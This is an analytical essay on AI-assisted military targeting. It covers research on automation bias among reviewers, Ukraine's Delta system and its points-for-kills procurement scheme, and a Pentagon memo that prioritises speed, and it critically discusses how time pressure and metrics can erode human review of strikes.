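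| Reviewers on duty | Average review | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 minutes | 99% | About 3 hours |
| 8 | 10 minutes | 87% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 10 minutes | 77% | 2 minutes |
| 7 | 9 minutes | 89% | 8 minutes |

Adding an eighth reviewer almost eliminates the queue, but so does asking the original seven to spend one minute less on each target, which needs no extra money or staff. A commander can easily see a three-hour queue, particularly if a launcher awaiting review has driven away, but would find it much harder to see what each reviewer skipped to save a minute.

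These sums apply to decisions per day, which can differ greatly from strikes per day. The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, but staff may have studied many of them long before. If they had prepared 1,000 targets evenly over 100 days, they would have reviewed ten a day, and two people could have given each target an hour. Even in the ordinary air tasking cycle, planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, which a count of strikes leaves out. Dividing the seconds in a day by the number of strikes is therefore a poor way to estimate review time. The estimate is better when staff find and strike targets on the same day, or when a long campaign has used up the prepared targets, as happened in Gaza.

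Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate the people and time that a judgement needs. They add that a force with fewer people in the process would cope less well if the software failed. Yet their own paper lists moving people "no longer required for review and coordination" to other jobs among the benefits of using software to plan ammunition supply.

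The other risks they list help explain why reviewers are still needed. A model that learned to recognise tanks in European or winter landscapes may miss them in a desert, and a model trained on sharp images may do badly with blurred ones. Classifiers can report high confidence when they are wrong, and operators generally have no tool to warn them. People therefore have to catch the errors, but the two researchers also give reasons why they may not. People who use AI tools heavily tend to score lower on critical thinking, and officers may stop double-checking information because they assume the system has already checked it.

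### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) trace the accidents to an error in an automated decision aid, made worse by an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

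The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Experiments have to measure both mistakes, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias but would still be useless.

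Horowitz and Kahn designed a test of this kind and gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at drawings of ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of each one's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

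People with the least background in AI switched their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they recognise its limits as they learn more. But these rates include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a low rate could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had much experience with chatbots.

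### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. For the trials in which the AI was wrong, the same study estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates are about twice as high mainly because they leave out the trials in which the AI was right. They are also adjusted for differences between the groups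 in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The higher pair of figures is the better guide to what happens when software gets a target wrong, but it probably still understates how often people gave up a correct answer, because some participants were already wrong when the AI agreed with them and had no right answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the real rounds before receiving advice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's. These estimates are rough, but they match a reviewer's job more closely.

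The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. They counted everyone who received correct advice and did not switch, again as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice. For the cadets, that total was 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier trial in which an AI gave advice. So a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer seems to count as having rejected its advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so the 45 per cent figure does not mean that officers would reject nearly half of the correct advice they receive.

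The finding on automation bias is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and took the test three years later. The gap between the groups remained after the statistical adjustments, and neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Military training could explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so could the kind of person West Point admits. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

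The cadets also switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and it would be sensible in a real headquarters. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser's errors were just as random as the other's. Officers who trust testing need accurate test results. The Air Force reportedly lacked them for a targeting model that it believed to be 90 per cent accurate.

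The survey took a median of 12 minutes and put cadets under no pressure from a superior, so it could not measure how people decide with a commander waiting or ten hours into a night shift. The cadets always saw both possible answers, so the experiment also could not show whether they would notice an enemy aircraft if the AI gave no alert. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

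### When reviewers cannot check the evidence

Reviewers do much worse when they have little evidence of their own. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with a simulated armed drone. Volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

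Although the robot had told participants it could make mistakes, they changed their identification 58 per cent of the time when it disagreed in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

The volunteers were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The contrast with West Point is still useful, because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone volunteers had only a fading memory to check the robot's answer against. A reviewer who has the original video and the informant's full report is closer to the cadets' position, and one who has only a blurred frame with a yellow box on it is closer to the volunteers'.

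Time pressure can also leave reviewers with less evidence. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 people judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Each participant saw some pairs for 2 seconds, some for 5 and some for 10. They then saw a simulated facial-recognition system's decision and gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and participants knew this.

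The system improved people's accuracy at every speed, most when they had only 2 seconds. But when it was wrong, its advice made them less accurate at every speed. On average, people using the system did worse than the system alone. People with only 2 seconds had seen so little that they probably needed the machine most and had the least basis for correcting it. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

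Time pressure had a less straightforward effect on specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment about 7 per cent of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether hurried people rely more or less on automation.

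A better interface may not solve the problem either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the richest interface tested made people more willing to follow the AI than the simplest did, but no better at telling when it was wrong. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. With the richest interface, participants followed correct advice in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent with the simplest, but they overrode wrong advice in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent.

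The table brings together the experiments that measured mistakes after wrong advice. The percentages measure different things, so they are not a ranking.

| Experiment | Participants | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets / public | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% / 18.2% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Gave up a correct assessment after wrong advice | About 7% |
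| Holbrook and colleagues | Volunteers, first / second experiment | Changed their identification when the robot disagreed at random | 58% / 67% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Users of the simplest / richest interface | Followed the AI's advice when it was wrong | 56% / 65% |

None of these experiments tested Maven or any other system now in military use. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and matching faces is a different task from selecting targets. Still, in every experiment, with tasks involving anything from aircraft to tumour cells, some people gave up a correct answer because of the machine's advice, though how many did so varied enormously.

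Some of this evidence seems to support removing the reviewer. In the face-matching experiment, the average person and the machine together did worse than the machine alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants using the richest interface were right in at most 67 per cent of trials, but would have been right in 75 per cent if they had always followed the AI. If a reviewer's only job were to label vehicles, a good enough classifier might well do better alone.

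But a reviewer also has to ask whether the clinic has moved patients into the warehouse and whether the strike is worth the danger to them, and label accuracy scores don't cover either question. An average also gives every error the same weight, although mistaking a launcher for a lorry has very different consequences from mistaking a lorry full of people for a launcher.

### Advice on whose lives to risk

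Advice can also influence how officers weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Sacrificing all the civilians led to the fewest deaths, 4 million, while sacrificing all the soldiers led to 6 million.

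The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths. About 48 per cent of the cadets changed their choice, and the rate was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

Very few cadets wrote that they were simply following the adviser. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the number of deaths or a soldier's duty to protect civilians. A reviewer's explanation after a strike may therefore not show how much the recommendation influenced the decision. The result was the same with a human adviser, which suggests that the problem is older than AI. A persuasive staff officer could have had the same effect, but only on one headquarters, while a software recommendation can reach every headquarters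 that uses the system.

A cautious reviewer may also want to say "I don't know" and ask for another day. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated this answer. The advice was usually wrong, and people with access to it gave more incorrect answers and felt more confident in them. When accuracy earned a reward, they used the AI less and said "I don't know" somewhat more, but still much less often than people without AI.

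This finding is particularly worrying for targeting because a person who cannot identify a target is supposed to hold fire or look for more information. The participants were not military reviewers, and soldiers who know that a mistake could kill civilians might be more cautious. In the drone experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was hostile. But if answering "I don't know" adds to a backlog that saying "yes" would clear, time pressure will push reviewers in the same direction as the advice.

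### Options that never reach the screen

In the aircraft and drone experiments, people could see both possible answers. Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that software can also determine the outcome earlier, by leaving options off the screen. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command.

With automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. The Patriot crews of 2003 could see evidence that contradicted the automated classification but mistakenly trusted it anyway. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software shows one "best" target and filters out the others, so the commander can only approve it or turn it down. That commander may weigh everything on the screen correctly and still choose badly because the alternatives are hidden.

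Suppose the software finds 1,000 possible targets and shows a reviewer the top 50. The reviewer studies all 50, makes no mistakes and rejects 20. The review looks excellent, even though nobody has examined the other 950, which may include a launcher that fires that night.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's security cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's footage below stronger matches elsewhere. When another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error because the footage still existed, but would have had little reason to search it without the second sensor.

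Human staffs also filter information. No commander in 2003 saw everything the analysts had set aside, and much of the available imagery went unwatched. Ranking software can narrow a commander's choice, but it may also widen it by bringing forward a target that a tired analyst would have missed. Talbert's evidence, mainly the exercise and the disputed reports about Lavender, does not show how often software hides a better option. That risk is probably greatest when everyone relies on the same ranking, because analysts working separately would tend to overlook different things.

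Talbert blames institutions more than software. He argues that if institutions reward output and treat hesitation as a fault, their systems will narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. He accepts that missile defence may need machine speed, since a person may not have time to compare alternatives before the missile lands. He wants to protect human judgement mainly for planned and strategic strikes, where delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

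Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that putting a person only at the end of the process can create the mere appearance of control, because earlier choices about data and processing have already shaped the recommendation. She also warns that automation bias grows under stress, which is hard to avoid in war.

### What training can do about volume

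The best reason for optimism is that some groups resist wrong advice better than others. The cadets did, and the more experienced pathology experts also relied less on the AI. In the experiments in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI gave a wrong label, people recruited online were wrong in 75.5 per cent of cases and experienced tutors were still wrong in 66 per cent.

None of these studies took similar people, trained half of them and compared the results, so they cannot show how much training alone achieves. There is still a reasonable case for training. It can help people know the task well, which gives them more evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's, and it can teach them where a particular system tends to fail.

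However, a larger number of recommendations can cancel out the benefit. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong. Reviewers would let through about 8 of them if they accepted wrong advice at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3 per cent, and about 18 at the public's rate of 18.2 per cent. If commanders responded to the better result by raising the number of recommendations to 2,200, with the same share of errors, the trained reviewers would also let through about 18. This assumes they would have as much time for each target as before, which would require more than twice as many reviewers.

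Training also cannot make up for an order to check less, such as the reported Israeli instruction to confirm only that a target was male. A well-trained reviewer who wants to wait another day can do so only if the procedure allows it and someone is willing to accept the delay.

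## How Ukraine counts and rewards strikes

Ukraine's government gives military units points for hits they can prove on video. The units spend those points on drones and other equipment, so a drone crew that waits another day before striking can miss out on supplies as well as the target. Units submit their claims through Delta, the same software they use to find and share targets.

### From the drone's camera to the gun

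Delta began as a shared digital map and now combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an assault regiment using it in a bunker on the eastern front. Coloured frames on live video showed Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and doubtful cases in orange. When a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer entered his coordinates. A marker appeared on a map that every unit nearby could see, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to drone teams from two other units.

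Delta also keeps a record of each target. Clicking on a howitzer shows when someone first saw it, how often Ukrainian forces have attacked it and which units did so. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, users can also contact the person who reported an object. This helps them check an old or doubtful report, but they are unlikely to do so when the target is a man running for cover.

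Kropyva and GIS Arta have a narrower purpose, which is to help direct artillery fire. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, a volunteer group built Kropyva in 2014. A scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the app sends them to the nearest battery and does the ballistic calculations. By one 2022 count, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners used it. GIS Arta shares enemy locations in real time, and people often compare it to Uber because it matches targets with guns much as Uber matches passengers with drivers. The three researchers are unsure whether either program uses AI, and some experts call them traditional software. Much of Ukraine's speed may therefore come from networked tablets and routine calculations rather than AI.

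Delta includes an AI component called Avengers, which searches video for enemy equipment. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025) reports that Avengers detects 70 per cent of Russian hardware, in 2.2 seconds on average. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how many of its detections are false alarms.

The reported time savings measure different things. Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, gave one figure for Delta to Business Insider (2025), and a battalion chief of staff gave Méheut and Konovalova another. The figure for GIS Arta comes from *GrAI-assisted Artillery (GIS Arta)*, an entry in an undated online catalogue that calls the program AI.

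| System | Before | After | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes | Detecting a target to passing on the data | Business Insider, November 2025 |
| Delta | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | Reporting a position to firing the first shells | Méheut and Konovalova, August 2026 |
| GIS Arta | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute | A "fire mission", with no further definition | The catalogue, undated |
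| Kropyva | No figure | No figure | | |

Myronenko compared a worst case with a typical one, which exaggerates the gain, and his two-minute figure covers only the time before anyone fires. The battalion officer's figures are more useful because they include the time up to the first shells, but they describe only one unit. GIS Arta's one-minute figure probably excludes the shell's flight time, at least at long range, because a 155mm shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*.

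Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable*, a blog post about GIS Arta, notes that verifying the target complicates a fire mission and that American forces must also check for collateral damage. One minute is hardly enough for either check unless someone has done it beforehand. At the Washington hearing Oliverio covered, Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She warned that a person who presses an approval button is not necessarily in control.

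### How a hit pays for a drone

The scheme is called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes an April 2026 claim by the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit. An attack drone filmed a Russian soldier until just before it reached him, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body. The brigade submitted both recordings because each claim needs at least two supporting videos.

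Someone then has to confirm the hit. *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* (Parker, 2026) reports that Sir Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, watched this happen at a Ukrainian headquarters in the summer of 2026. Crews uploaded their recordings, assessors checked each one independently, and a large screen showed the running total of Russians killed, which rose by eight in two hours.

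Once a strike is confirmed, the points go into the unit's account. The unit chooses from more than 800 products on Brave1 Market, a government website, and orders directly from the manufacturer, and the state handles payment and delivery, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. The first order, in August 2025, took six days to reach the front, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*.

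Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that more than 400 units now take part and that they ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026), 95 per cent of drone units have joined.

The full list of rates is secret, but officials have revealed parts of it. The table combines figures from Laichter's report and the Post's with the spring 2025 rates on a blog by Low (2025) and later figures from Mills's *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine*. The values for a drone operator and a prisoner are calculated from the rate for an infantryman.

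| Result | Latest public value | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an infantryman | 12 points | 6 until September 2025 |
| Killing a drone operator | 24 points | Double the infantry rate since April 2026 |
| Capturing a soldier | 120 points | Ten times the rate for killing one |
| Damaging a tank | 20 points | None |
| Destroying a tank | 40 points | None since spring 2025 |
| Destroying a mobile rocket system | Up to 50 points | None |
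| Shooting down a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone | Five times the rate for an ordinary Shahed | New on 4 December 2026; the Shahed rate is not public |

### Steering crews by changing the tariff

A change in points can alter what a unit looks for. Suppose a crew destroys a tank on one in ten flights when it hunts tanks, and kills a soldier on one in three when it hunts infantry. At the spring 2025 rates, hunting tanks earns an average of 4 points a flight and hunting infantry earns 2. Doubling the points for killing a soldier makes the two equal. If the Russians then pull back their tanks, so that only one tank-hunting flight in twenty succeeds, hunting infantry earns twice as many points as hunting tanks.

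Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that battlefield conditions had forced the change. Russian forces had moved their equipment away from the front and were sending small groups of infantry forward instead. Crews would probably have targeted infantry somewhat more anyway, because fewer vehicles were within reach.

The new rate for jet-powered drones is meant to influence what units buy as well as what they shoot at. The points should encourage them to use fast interceptor drones and autonomous gun turrets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"* ("Soldiers will receive ePoints for destroying jet-powered 'Shaheds'"). In March 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also began rewarding snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation, and giving extra points for new ways of using unmanned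 systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*.

It is harder to establish how much the tariff changes results. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* says Russian casualties in September 2025 were double those of October 2024, partly because of the higher rate for infantry. But that rate took effect only in September, and by then the Russians had also changed their tactics. A better test would compare units that joined the scheme at different times, accounting for differences in the fighting in their sectors.

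### How counting feeds more strikes

Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who championed the scheme, called it a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which killing more infantry earns a unit more drones, which can then kill more infantry. In an invented example, two units each start with 100 drones, earn 12 points per kill and exchange 3 points for each new drone. If 30 per cent of the first unit's drones each kill a soldier, it earns enough points to replace its 100 drones with 120. If the second unit's rate is 20 per cent, it gets only 80. After six such rounds, the first unit has about 299 drones and the second has 26.

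The points don't show whether the stronger unit has better pilots or faces more Russians and less jamming. In practice the gap would be smaller because, as Laichter notes, the market supplements the equipment the army supplies centrally.

The points system has also changed how units organise themselves. The New York Times' *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025) reports that some infantry units without a full drone unit created one to earn equipment. Each new team adds pilots who look for whatever earns points and cameras that record it.

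The recordings can then help improve the detection software, which Ukraine trains on millions of hours of battlefield video. Confirmed claims are particularly useful examples because someone has already checked what the drone hit. Better detection leads crews to more targets of the same kind, and their strikes produce more examples. A model trained mainly on such clips would probably become good at finding soldiers and vehicles, but its training data would include few farmers or empty trucks that a crew had rightly left alone. Rejected claims and abandoned attacks could provide such examples if the developers kept and labelled them.

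Ukraine's monthly total of confirmed hits rose 89 per cent between January and June 2026, from 105,798 to 200,218, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, since Delta replaced two paper reporting forms early that year. The total also includes Russian drones shot down, so it would rise if Russia sent more of them.

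### What the scheme does well

Ukraine does not have enough drones, and the points system sends more of them to units that have shown they can use them. *Ukraine's New Point-Based Rewards System for Drone Operators*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that successful units no longer need to crowdfund. Ukraine's points buy equipment for the unit, whereas Russia pays its soldiers cash, such as $2,400 for destroying a helicopter.

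Commanders also learn quickly which products work. A unit that dislikes a drone can order another model, and the ministry uses orders and combat records to decide what to buy centrally. When a new threat appears, the ministry can change the tariff without reorganising brigades.

A points scheme can also encourage restraint and rescue. Units earn ten times as much for taking a prisoner as for killing a soldier, and more for evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot than for hitting an infantry position, as Al-Majdalani (2026) notes in *Gamified War in Ukraine*. Airwars found no American civilian-harm assessment that examined the technology behind a strike, but Ukraine could use its archive to improve identification by comparing its software's assessment of a target with what the videos later showed.

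### What the scheme leaves out

Al-Majdalani's main objection is based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Crews may choose targets for the points even when hitting them contributes little to the battle, and may send several drones after the same target. Repairing equipment, bringing supplies forward and holding an exposed trench can matter just as much, but are harder to score. The ministry now rewards some logistics and reconnaissance missions, which only partly corrects the imbalance.

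*Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare*, a magazine report, describes a team launching drones at the last known position of two Russian soldiers while other teams nearby launch their own, "competing for the kill". The extra drones could be wasteful, but they could also be sensible. If each drone has a one-in-three chance of hitting, three drones raise the chance of at least one hit to 70 per cent, and the regiment in the bunker needed more than one attempt. The competition's effect on deliberation is more worrying. If a slower crew loses the points to a faster one, a Ukrainian crew has a reason to hurry even without the Pentagon's cycle-time metrics, which reward speed directly.

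The checks before a strike may also be lighter than those for awarding points. A claim needs two videos and review by an independent assessor. In the bunker, three drones were in the air soon after one officer entered a soldier's location, although the commander was present and everyone could watch the target live. Assessors can reject a claim, but they review it after the strike, when the person in the video may already be dead.

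The points system may also draw crews away from targets far behind the front, because soldiers near the front are easier to reach and film than a distant depot. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told the Post that killing infantry alone would not win the war and that Ukraine most needed to strike deeper. The ministry seems aware of the problem, since it planned to adjust points for distance, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

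Other objections are moral. Knighton admired the Ukrainians' resolve but was uncomfortable with a scheme that lets them spend points earned from kills in what looks like an ordinary online shop. In the Spartan Brigade's video, the soldier throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. He may have been panicking or trying to surrender. The higher reward for prisoners gives crews a reason to care whether a soldier is surrendering, but an attack drone seconds from impact cannot take a prisoner.

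### The comparison with Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, American commanders had no clear front line to judge progress by, so they counted enemy dead. Officers under pressure to report high numbers inflated the count, and some units recorded dead civilians as guerrillas. General William Westmoreland, the US commander, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost fighters faster than it could replace them.

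Ukraine's leaders have a similar aim. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because Russia could not send that many reinforcements. Officials counted more than 35,200 losses in April and said Russia was already losing more troops than it could mobilise. But these totals combine dead and wounded, and some of the wounded may return to the front. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, thinks Russia is probably losing more men than it recruits but doubts it will run out of soldiers.

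Ukraine has better evidence for its strike counts than the United States had for its own. An American patrol in Vietnam could report bodies that nobody else saw, while a Ukrainian unit has to show its hit on video. The strike totals the United States published for Iran also came without such proof for each target. Ukrainian crews also mostly face uniformed soldiers along a known front. Video would have exposed many of the invented deaths in Vietnam, but Westmoreland could not have learned from it whether the real ones were bringing the war closer to an end.

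### When speed is a matter of survival

Ukrainian gunners have little choice but to work fast. According to RUSI, Russian forces can complete a targeting cycle in three minutes when their system works, though it sometimes takes 30, so a Ukrainian battery that needs 20 minutes to fire may come under fire first.

Yet even war did not make the army adopt Delta at first. Volunteers fighting Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine developed it to replace chains of radio calls, but the army largely kept to paper maps and radios for years, one of Delta's founders told Méheut and Konovalova. That changed in 2022, when Russian columns were approaching Kyiv and he used Delta to find their weak points. The developers released more than 30 updates that year. Ukraine only officially adopted the system across its defence forces in August 2024, and a year later the defence minister ordered its use at every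 level, Janes reports. Kropyva was still popular then.

Small units had therefore worked out how to use these tools long before there was a common procedure. One territorial defence battalion built the video-analysis program that later became part of Delta. This helped the tools fit the needs of people at the front, but it also let habits form before anyone had decided which checks everyone should follow.

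The points give units another reason to keep using Delta, because a drone strike now earns no points until assessors confirm it there. A unit that went back to paper would lose part of its drone supply. The scheme has outlasted its best-known champion, Fedorov, who lost his post as defence minister in July 2026. The ministry was still changing the tariff in December.

Foreign forces are paying attention to Delta. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units using it inflicted heavy simulated losses on NATO formations. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that the American system does not. But a headquarters choosing buildings in another country from a target list rarely faces an enemy battery that could hit it within three minutes, so it needs another reason to work as fast.

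## How the fast process becomes the standard one

A headquarters far from any enemy battery may still adopt a fast process because its leaders order it, pay for it and train people to use it. After a while, going back can be harder than carrying on, because each new user, dataset and trained officer makes the fast process easier to choose again and harder to replace. Economists call this effect of earlier choices on later ones path dependence.

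Suppose a headquarters can prepare a target list by hand in 30 hours of staff time. With new software it takes 40 hours, because nobody knows the program yet. Each time staff use the software, they learn more and load more data, which saves two hours on the next list. Each use also leaves them less practiced at working by hand, which adds an hour to the manual method.

| Lists already prepared with the software | Hours for the next list with the software | Hours for the next list by hand |
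|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |

Without an order, the staff would keep working by hand. If a commander orders them to use the software for the first four lists, they will choose it themselves for the fifth. Suppose that after ten lists someone finds a fault that requires 15 hours of extra checking per list. Each list then takes 35 hours with the software, longer than the 30 hours it took by hand at the start. But working by hand now takes 40 hours, so the staff stay with the software and have a strong incentive to skip the checks.

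Entrenchment happens when a way of working becomes the default and is hard to abandon. The economist Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was better. Their objection applies to targeting software too, since a process can last simply because it works well. Entrenchment is easier to recognise by asking how hard it would be to stop using the process.

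### Orders from the top

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, sets out to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". He wants the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people want. Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk. He applies the comparison to everything from office paperwork to Agent Network, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

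The claim is much easier to accept for missile defence than for striking a warehouse that will still be there next week. Hegseth could reply that delay leaves staff with the old methods, which NATO was using when it bombed the Chinese embassy in 1999. That is a good reason to want better software, but it doesn't justify testing the software less.

To back up the demand for speed, Hegseth's memo orders the Pentagon's AI office to track how fast seven flagship projects deploy their software and how much they cut cycle time. Cycle time is the time from detecting a target to striking it, or from starting a process to finishing it. The office must report these figures to the deputy secretary every month. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and officials will decide what to fund and what to drop mainly from those results.

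None of the measures in the memo explicitly counts wrong recommendations, rejections by reviewers or civilian harm. Officials could include all of these under "mission impact", but cycle time is far easier to measure because a computer can calculate it from two timestamps. To count wrong recommendations, someone has to find out what each building really was. Funding systems by usage also creates a loop like the one in Ukraine's points scheme. A popular system gets more money, which pays for improvements and training that attract more users.

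Hegseth also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not written into statute. His list of barriers includes those to data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, testing and certification. It does not mention the legal review of targets or the no-strike list, and the board cannot waive the law. But much of the targeting procedure is in manuals rather than statutes, and the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Waiving tests could also weaken human review, because officers who trust tested software, as the West Point cadets did, need to know whether the tests took place.

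Several of the orders put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go slower. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. The Pentagon's cost-assessment director must review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. Staff would normally practise working by hand in exercises without AI, so cutting the budget for those exercises would make the manual method slower and harder to return to. However, a review need not end in a cut, and commanders can include AI in an exercise while still practising without it for a day.

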